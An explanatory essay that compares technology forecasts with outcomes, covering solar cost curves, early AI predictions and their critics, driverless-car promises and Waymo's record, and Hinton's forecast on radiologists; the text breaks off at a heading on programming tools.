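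Wright's law did best, but a generalised **Moore's law**, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, did almost as well. A rule based only on yearly production did worse over short periods. One that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but made such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's.

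Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew at a steady rate. When production grows by a fixed percentage each year, a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's would not. The difference matters to a government considering a subsidy, because a subsidy buys panels sooner under either law but makes later panels cheaper only under Wright's. The data contain too few changes of pace to show which law is right.

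These tests put the actual later production figures into Wright's law, but a real forecaster would have to guess them. A forecaster who used the IEA's projections of future installations instead would have predicted far too small a fall in cost. However, Moore's law does almost as well without any production figures, so knowing them can't be the main reason these rules succeed.

A cost forecast is more useful to a planner with an estimate of how wrong it might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the likely errors for Moore's law by treating each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and checked the result on 53 technologies. Way and colleagues used a similar method for Wright's law. In earlier tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method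 had predicted.

Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and data ending in 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They put the cost at large plants at about two-thirds of that for homes, which implies about 4 cents and a range of 2 to 8. EcoWatch's *Renewables Likely Cost Less Than Previously Thought, Study Finds* gives the actual cost as 6.8 cents in 2019, down from 37.8 cents in 2010. The 2019 figure matches large plants, so the forecast was somewhat too optimistic, but the actual cost was within its range.

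The evidence for these rules is not fully independent, because J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote the studies by Nagy and colleagues, by Farmer and Lafond, and by Way and colleagues. The samples may also favour the rules. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which would exclude a product that failed after three years.

### Specialists against the formulas

The integrated assessment models are formulas with human assumptions built in, so their failure is little evidence of what specialists would predict if asked. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested specialists' predictions more directly. In an **expert elicitation**, researchers ask specialists for a range of likely values as well as a best estimate. The team gathered 25 data sets from elicitations conducted between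 2007 and 2016. For six energy technologies, they could compare the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019 and with those of four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law.

The formulas' middle estimates were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the actual cost should fall outside it about one time in ten. The actual cost fell outside the experts' ranges much more often than outside the formulas'. The experts tended to give narrower ranges, which is a sign of overconfidence.

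Both approaches nevertheless predicted costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during the period, so that costs fell faster than even the past trend implied. This also means the six results are not independent tests. The forecasts covered at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues do not claim that formulas generally predict better than experts.

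Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that solar power in 2019 already cost less than the lowest costs that experts had forecast for 2030 when asked in 2009 and 2010. In NREL's *A Decade of Transformation*, Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recalls that analysts had expected large American solar projects to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050, but the cost was already down to $1,000 in 2022.

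Experts also underestimated how fast battery prices would fall. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that predicted battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. Experts do revise their forecasts, sometimes by a lot. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs about half those predicted in 2015.

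The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir offers a social explanation in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*: experts risk ridicule if they predict that something will get 80% cheaper in ten years, even though solar has done it. Tetlock made a similar point about high-status forecasters. Concern for reputation doesn't affect a formula's predictions.

This evidence doesn't separate builders from policy staff, since a specialist surveyed in an elicitation might make panels or only study them. Nagy and colleagues' paper does include one correct forecast from the industry. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009 because materials became more expensive, and industry experts expected the rise to be brief. The rise did end soon, and the steepest fall in costs followed.

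### When the rule fails

Way and colleagues find that the inflation-adjusted costs of the great majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, so forecasters have no falling trend to extend. Coal, oil and gas companies have improved their methods enormously, but they have also used up the easiest deposits, and prices are about where they were 140 years ago. Carbon capture has become no cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, despite hopeful forecasts, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

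Wright's law can still be fitted to nuclear power's record, which gives a negative *b* and a forecast of further cost increases. The mistake is to assume that any technology will follow solar's curve once governments buy enough of it.

*The momentum of the solar energy transition* attributes solar's rapid progress to a simple, modular product that factories can mass-produce. A panel maker can try an improvement on the next batch within weeks. A nuclear reactor takes years to build, often to a design altered for its site, so its engineers get few chances to repeat what worked. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* also links how fast costs fall to how complex a design is and how much it must be customised. Experts can judge those features better than they can judge future costs. Engineers may therefore be most useful for deciding whether a technology is more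 like a solar panel or a reactor, while forecasters estimate its future cost by extrapolating the past trend.

*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* traces much of the progress in solar panels to specialised manufacturing processes, but finds no such clear pattern for the rest of the system, which includes mounting and installation. As panels become a smaller share of a solar plant's cost, the total may follow the trend in panel prices less closely.

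Way and colleagues' forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water, are less accurate and much less certain than their forecasts for solar because the cost record for electrolysers is short and erratic. More data on the rate of learning would not fully solve this. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ materially even with the same assumed rate, depending on whether experience with one design or in one region also lowers costs for other designs or regions.

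A long trend can also break. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became scarce, and Gambhir warned that prices might eventually hit a floor. A floor is physically reasonable, since a panel can't cost less than its materials. But the modellers who set floors in advance put them too high, and someone extrapolating from past prices can't know where the real floor is.

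### Forecasts since 2022

Way and colleagues used their method to forecast the cost of replacing fossil fuels. If the world does so by about 2050, they give solar electricity a 95% chance of costing between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in that year. They estimate that this fast transition would save about $12 trillion compared with keeping the present system, or about $5 trillion if future savings count for less, and they give it a roughly 80% chance of being cheaper. The savings exclude any benefit from limiting climate change.

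The savings depend on the cost trends of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers continuing for decades. Way and colleagues also chose how fast each technology would spread rather than predicting it. A government that reads their result as a forecast would be making the same mistake as someone who reads the IEA's scenarios as forecasts.

So far, costs have continued to fall quickly. Woodwell Climate (2026) reports that solar prices fell by 14% a year over the past decade and battery prices by 20%, and that energy forecasts still typically assume only minor improvements. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies with more than 150 scenarios, all published since 2020, and reached a similar conclusion. The newer projections were better than the old ones, but most of the costs they projected for 2050 were close to those already seen in the market.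 For large solar plants in the United States, the projected cost in 2050 was 30% above the current one.

The IEA now expects far more solar than it used to. Its 2024 edition has solar output quadrupling by 2030 and becoming the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). The 2025 edition has solar additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). The lower figure is roughly what the world was already installing in 2024 by the agency's own count, so the agency is again forecasting nearly flat additions in that scenario, though at a much higher level. This forecast may turn out better, since solar can't grow by 44% a year forever and grids in many countries are struggling to absorb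 what they have. But the agency has expected growth to level off many times before, and its record suggests that the higher figure is likely to be closer.

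## Artificial intelligence, 1956 to 1973: founders, a philosopher and government reviewers

In 1956, forecasters of artificial intelligence had no record comparable to the decades of prices that forecasters of solar costs could extrapolate. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire gave the field its name that year. Its organisers had proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts this among the field's five famous predictions. Over the next seventeen years, the founders of AI, a philosopher and two sets of government reviewers tried to judge what computers would soon do.

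### Dated predictions by Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work on logic. Simon had trained as a social scientist, according to the online history *Newell and Simon*, but he was writing AI programs by the time he made his forecasts. In November 1957 he told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could now think, learn and create, and he made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon and Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

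Simon went further in the 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that Minsky later disputed the quotation, so it is weaker evidence than the other two predictions.

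| Prediction | Forecaster | Deadline | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Simon and Newell | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Simon and Newell | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, when a program settled a question in algebra from the 1930s |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | Simon and Newell | 1967 | No agreed date |
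| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | Simon and Newell | 1967 | Not by 2026 |
| Machines can do any work a person can do | Simon | 1985 | Not by 2026 |
| The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | Minsky | About 1997 | Not by 1997; people disagree about 2026 |

Where the table gives a year, the builders correctly predicted what computers would eventually be able to do, but expected it about thirty years too early. Predicting ten years when the answer is forty is a large error, though "never" would have been further from the truth.

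Simon and Newell seem to have assumed that early progress would continue at the same pace. In 1955 Newell had written that the mechanisms needed for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. Three years later, Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a computer could prove an important theorem or compose significant music with only a moderate extrapolation from existing programs. Their chess program was not yet fully debugged, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. This account comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) by Dreyfus, a hostile critic. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply from the builders' side, has a chapter on whether Simon really hid the difficulties.

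Other builders made the same mistake. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained this kind of error. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest problems first, and the few that remained were very hard.

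Some of these predictions also have no clear rule for deciding whether they came true. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The theorem was that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. The verdict can also depend on when a prediction is graded. In the 1957 talk, Simon also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that this was still some distance away. A reader in 2026 would judge it much closer.

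### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother, Stuart, who worked at RAND as a computer specialist. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through Stuart to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon were leading there. Hubert Dreyfus found that work on games, problem solving and translation had an early success followed by unexpected difficulty, while work on pattern recognition had difficulty from the start. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold.

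Dreyfus's first set of arguments was about the methods of the time. The chess program and others like it relied on **heuristics**, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to skip. Simon believed that human experts also searched through possibilities with heuristics, only better ones. Dreyfus pointed to a human chess player who, while thinking aloud, began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus concluded that a player takes in the whole board at the edge of attention, which makes one part look interesting, and only then starts counting out moves. He argued that people also see which features of a problem are essential, and can leave a word ambiguous until they need to be more precise.

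These arguments show at most that people and programs work differently, as Dreyfus acknowledged. A machine might reach the same results in a different way. He wrote that only experiment could show what faster computers and cleverer heuristics would achieve, though he suspected that the limit was near.

His second set of arguments was about digital computers in general. He argued that a computer can process only facts that someone has made explicit and unambiguous, and that everyday life does not supply facts in that form. One of his examples was betting on horses. A program could use each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average tipster. But the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The list of facts that might matter is endless, so a program would never finish checking them all, and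 if it ignored most of them it would sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

Language raised a similar problem. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Dreyfus saw a third problem in planning, because a program that decides which facts are relevant needs another program to guide that decision, which needs another in turn, without end. He concluded that digital computers could handle rote tasks and simple formal games such as draughts, and could make limited progress on chess, Go and difficult proofs, but could not handle natural language or recognise varied and distorted patterns at all.

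The arguments about method have held up better. Dreyfus was right that people and chess programs play differently; Deep Blue, for example, examined up to 200 million positions a second. But he was wrong that programs were near their limit. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program at MIT beat him. James Lighthill, a critic of the field, judged that by 1972 the best programs played as well as an experienced English county player.

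The argument about digital computers has failed. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of numerical weights, run on digital computers and now translate, converse and recognise faces without being given a list of the relevant facts. Wollowski (2024) judged in the course slides *Alchemy and AI* that such networks outperformed humans in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so that exception has become hard to defend.

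One can defend Dreyfus on the grounds that he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, not neural networks. He quoted with approval the engineer Claude Shannon, who wondered about a computer that would work with patterns and vague similarities and whose individual parts would have no easily described function. This is a fair description of a neural network. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished the school of AI that used logic from the school that simulated neurons and learning.

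But this defence is only partial, because in 1965 Dreyfus expected that such a machine could not be digital. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, but dismissed this as useless because nobody knew the brain's equations and the calculations would take far too long. Neural networks do not simulate the brain, but they too use digital arithmetic to produce behaviour that nobody has written out as rules. They became practical when computers became fast enough, which shows that Dreyfus had treated a limit of 1965 computers as permanent.

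### The ALPAC report on machine translation

American agencies began paying for machine translation in the 1950s, mainly to read Russian science. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on whether to continue the funding. ALPAC published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

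The committee had technical expertise of its own. Its chairman, John Pierce, came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, and its members included the computer scientist Alan Perlis and several linguists. Another member, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation in 1954. Before he joined the committee, he had written that the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was grim.

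ALPAC based its judgement on tests and prices. Readers of raw machine translations in physics were 21% slower and understood 29% less than readers of human translations. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. A public demonstration in 1954 had produced more readable English than the systems of 1964, but only because its organisers had chosen simple sentences. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation in ten years, more than it paid for a year of translation.

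The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out. It also printed the view of Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but thought nobody could say when.

ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding research on language and computers as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. Funding for machine translation nevertheless fell dramatically, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*. *ALPAC report*, published by the translation company Pangeanic, calls the effect exaggerated, since some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University.

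Ten years after the ALPAC report, its technical judgement looked right. Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. In 1977 Canada began translating weather forecasts by machine, which worked because forecasts use few words and repeat the same phrases. Fifty years after the report, free online services were translating for hundreds of millions of people. This doesn't contradict ALPAC, which had given no date and had published Yngve's prediction.

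ALPAC's view of demand proved less accurate. The committee saw no pressing need for machine translation because about 500 translators were registered for work with the employment service in Washington and nobody there was looking to hire one full-time. These facts reflected demand at the price of a human translator. When translation became almost free, people used it for menus, web pages and messages that no one would have paid a professional to translate.

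### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, and its chairman asked James Lighthill for an opinion from outside the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and described the result as the view of a lay person. The council published it with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many researchers he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

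Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw respectable progress in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain and mind. He was harsh about the third, which was supposed to connect the other two. He called it building robots, and it included general problem-solving programs. In his view, programs succeeded only when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

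Lighthill's main reason was the **combinatorial explosion**, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, a program that checks every line for four turns must examine 810,000 positions (30⁴), and one that checks six turns must examine 729 million. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore look only about two turns further ahead. Lighthill thought the explosion would quickly cancel out the benefit of more powerful computers. In chess it didn't, because programs learned to discard many lines early and computers became millions of times faster.

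Lighthill's forecasts for the rest of the century were good. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the century ended. No such system existed in 2000. He was too pessimistic about machines reading handwriting, which he considered completely out of reach. Banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

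The outcome looks very different over fifty years. General-purpose models now learn from enormous collections of text and can write, translate and program without anyone building in the details of each subject. It would be unfair to mark Lighthill wrong for this, because he refused to speculate beyond 2000 and said that no research decision should rest on such speculation. But his 25-year limit matters a great deal for basic research, which may take longer than that to produce useful results. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in his reply that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the practical work could hardly flourish without it.

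Lighthill also predicted that the middle category would lose prestige and then money, and his report helped to bring this about. According to the overview published with the report, British academics and the funding council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until 1982, and it became part of a national computing programme called Alvey. A forecast by someone who advises a funder is hard to score because the forecast can change the outcome.

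All three sceptical assessments were better guides to the next ten years than Simon's or Minsky's. Each started from the fact that the methods then in use were getting stuck, which was enough for a ten-year forecast but was little evidence about methods that nobody had developed yet. By 1975 Dreyfus had been right about translation and everyday language. This gave almost no support to his claim that digital computers would never manage them, because his forecast for the decade would have come true whether the obstacle was permanent or lasted forty years. Still, someone grading him in 1975 might reasonably have trusted the claim.

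### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Because predictions may be famous for being badly wrong, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave some indication of when machines would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

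The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". A date in that range is near enough to excite people but distant enough that the forecaster risks little embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions did not support it, as only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

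Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that the experts' predictions looked so poor. Experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had seen a human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by steady work, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new idea. Solar power mostly needed steady work. Forecasters who argued that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed assumed that AI also mostly needed steady work, and often gave no reason.

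The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that experts were still poor at making these predictions, because they disagreed so much and many of their past predictions had failed.

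Armstrong then recalculated the shares for four groups, separating researchers who aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities) from other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* calculated median dates for the same groups from the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries.

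| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different, though the medians for futurists and others are based on only six people each. AGI researchers expected AGI eighteen years sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be because they knew more about it, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table can't show which group was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived when the predictions were collected.

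Another of the study's arguments was also faulty. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions were probably no better. But by 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it had forecast AI in less than 22 years. As AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains, failed predictions are therefore bound to be mostly short-term ones. Comparing them with a collection that includes long-term predictions does little to show whether forecasters have improved.

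The collection also overstates how optimistic the early builders were as a group. It has only six predictions from before 1980, and all six put AI less than thirty years away. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 fellow researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, or the early 2020s. This figure is rough because the survey seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, but the respondents worked in the same field and period as Simon and Minsky.

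## Driverless cars, radiology and programming: builders predicting how their technology would be used

Simon and Minsky mainly predicted what machines would be able to do. Later builders of AI have also predicted how soon people would ride in driverless cars, stop needing radiologists and write software faster. Enough of their deadlines have passed to check the predictions.

### Promises about driverless cars

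Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 and announced a year later that its prototypes were driving safely on roads around San Francisco. Company leaders soon began predicting when everyone else would have such cars. Quartz, Rinehart (2024), Techyes (2024) and The Ringer (2019) record many of these promises.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Tesla makes self-driving cars by 2016 | It did not |
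| 2014 | Travis Kalanick, Uber | The change takes decades, perhaps until 2035 | Still open |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | Urmson's son has no need to learn to drive when he turns 16, in about 2020 | In 2020 the American public could hail a driverless car only around Phoenix |
| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | Baidu sells self-driving cars in China by 2020 | It did not |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides are driverless within five years | Nowhere near most, in 2021 or in 2026 |
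| 2016 | Ford | Ford mass-produces cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | It did not |
| 2018 | General Motors | The same, by 2019 | It did not |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million self-driving Teslas are on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small taxi service in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Financial analysts at Morgan Stanley were no more careful, expecting complete self-driving ability as early as 2018 and driverless cars throughout the market by 2026.

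Many of these forecasters were executives rather than builders, and an executive who is raising money has a reason to name an early date. Kalanick had a reason to predict a slow change, because he was reassuring Uber's drivers. Some engineers were more cautious. Electrek (2025) contrasts Musk's forecasts with the views of Tesla's former self-driving leaders, including Andrej Karpathy, who advised people to be sceptical of demonstrations. A 2016 Tesla video of a car apparently driving itself persuaded even Rinehart, a sceptic, but a former Tesla engineer later testified to having helped stage it.

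Still, salesmanship can't fully explain the wrong forecasts. Urmson, an engineer who led one of the most advanced projects in the world, was wrong too, and the companies backed their forecasts with money. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* puts the industry's spending on driverless vehicles at about $100 billion.

### Driverless service in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, compared with eight for Tesla and one for Amazon's Zoox, according to *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026). Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. It reported the same number of rides in March, when it served only ten cities, so its reported goal of a million a week by the end of 2026 now looks out of reach.

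Brooks, who was not selling driverless cars, made his own forecasts with specific dates in January 2018. He expected that no American city would have a driverless taxi before 2032 that would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco by the start of 2025. He hesitates to call his forecast wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble and the cars are more restrictive than human drivers about where they stop. These are limitations, but most people in 2018 would probably have called Waymo's service a driverless taxi, so Brooks was several years too pessimistic.

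His forecast of how far the service would spread has done better. He expected driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 Waymo was in five and had promised to double that number during the year. It tripled the number instead, but is still far short of 50.

Waymo's cars have a good safety record in cities. Waymo's own analysis, described in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), found that up to June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo estimated the human figure, partly by correcting for minor crashes that drivers never report. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found almost the same gap, 81%, in about 50 million miles of earlier driving. ConsumerAffairs'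 *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* also reports that the cars' overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small.

Waymo's figures cover only city streets, and its cars have done worse on freeways. The company had been working towards freeway driving since 2009 and began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

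On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo later recalled 4,488 cars over eleven incidents in closed lanes since the start of October. None of the incidents caused an injury. The company's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways, according to AutoSpies (2026, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*).

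### Why the cars came late

Regulation seems to account for little of the delay. Nevada legalised driverless cars in 2011, years before anyone had a driverless taxi service to offer there. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways, but only after they had driven into construction zones, Waymo had corrected the fault, and they had driven into construction zones again.

Cost mattered more. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and it closed. An article in The Conversation predicted that more expensive capital would hold back other young companies too. General Motors shut down its taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Paying remote staff also reduces the savings from not having a driver. The companies don't publish how often a car needs help, but Brooks reports a common belief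 that it happens every few miles. Technical problems caused part of the financial delay, since investors would probably have been more patient if the cars had been nearly ready.

The largest obstacle was rare situations. If something odd happens once in every 100,000 miles of driving, an average American driver would meet it about once in seven years. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so they would have met it about 500 times. There are also many kinds of rare situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists flooded streets, stopped school buses and a fireworks display. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then drove forward into a collision.

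Several rare situations can also coincide. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Handling such things reliably is part of a car's capability, so the builders' main mistake was about their own field. Their cars could handle ordinary driving early, and they took this as a sign that the rest was close. Bar-Hillel had described the same error among translation researchers half a century earlier. Better AI may not remove the problem quickly. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate,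 and that putting cars on the road safely takes more than a better model.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that such networks would outperform radiologists within five years, and he compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down (quoted in full by Halamka and Cerrato). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he said it would take ten years at most.

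Both periods are now over, and radiologists are doing well. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 400 radiologists at its base in Minnesota in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* also cites a projection by the American College of Radiology that the number of radiologists will grow by 26% over thirty years. One hospital group may not be typical, but the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, which suggests that demand is strong across the country.

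The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic work from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on matters outside it, such as what else radiologists do, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether faster reading leads doctors to order more scans. The number of radiologists is good evidence against the advice but much weaker evidence about whether software can read an image as well as a person.

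Radiologists have taken up AI, mostly as an aid. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Many European clinics have two radiologists read every mammogram, and some now use AI in place of one of them.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together, and says that AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). He admitted his mistake more frankly than most forecasters do, but he narrowed the claim only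 after he knew the outcome. The narrower claim also doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals would still have needed people for everything besides reading images. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a hospital that followed his advice in 2016 would have been short of new ones by the early 2020s.

### Programmers and their AI tools

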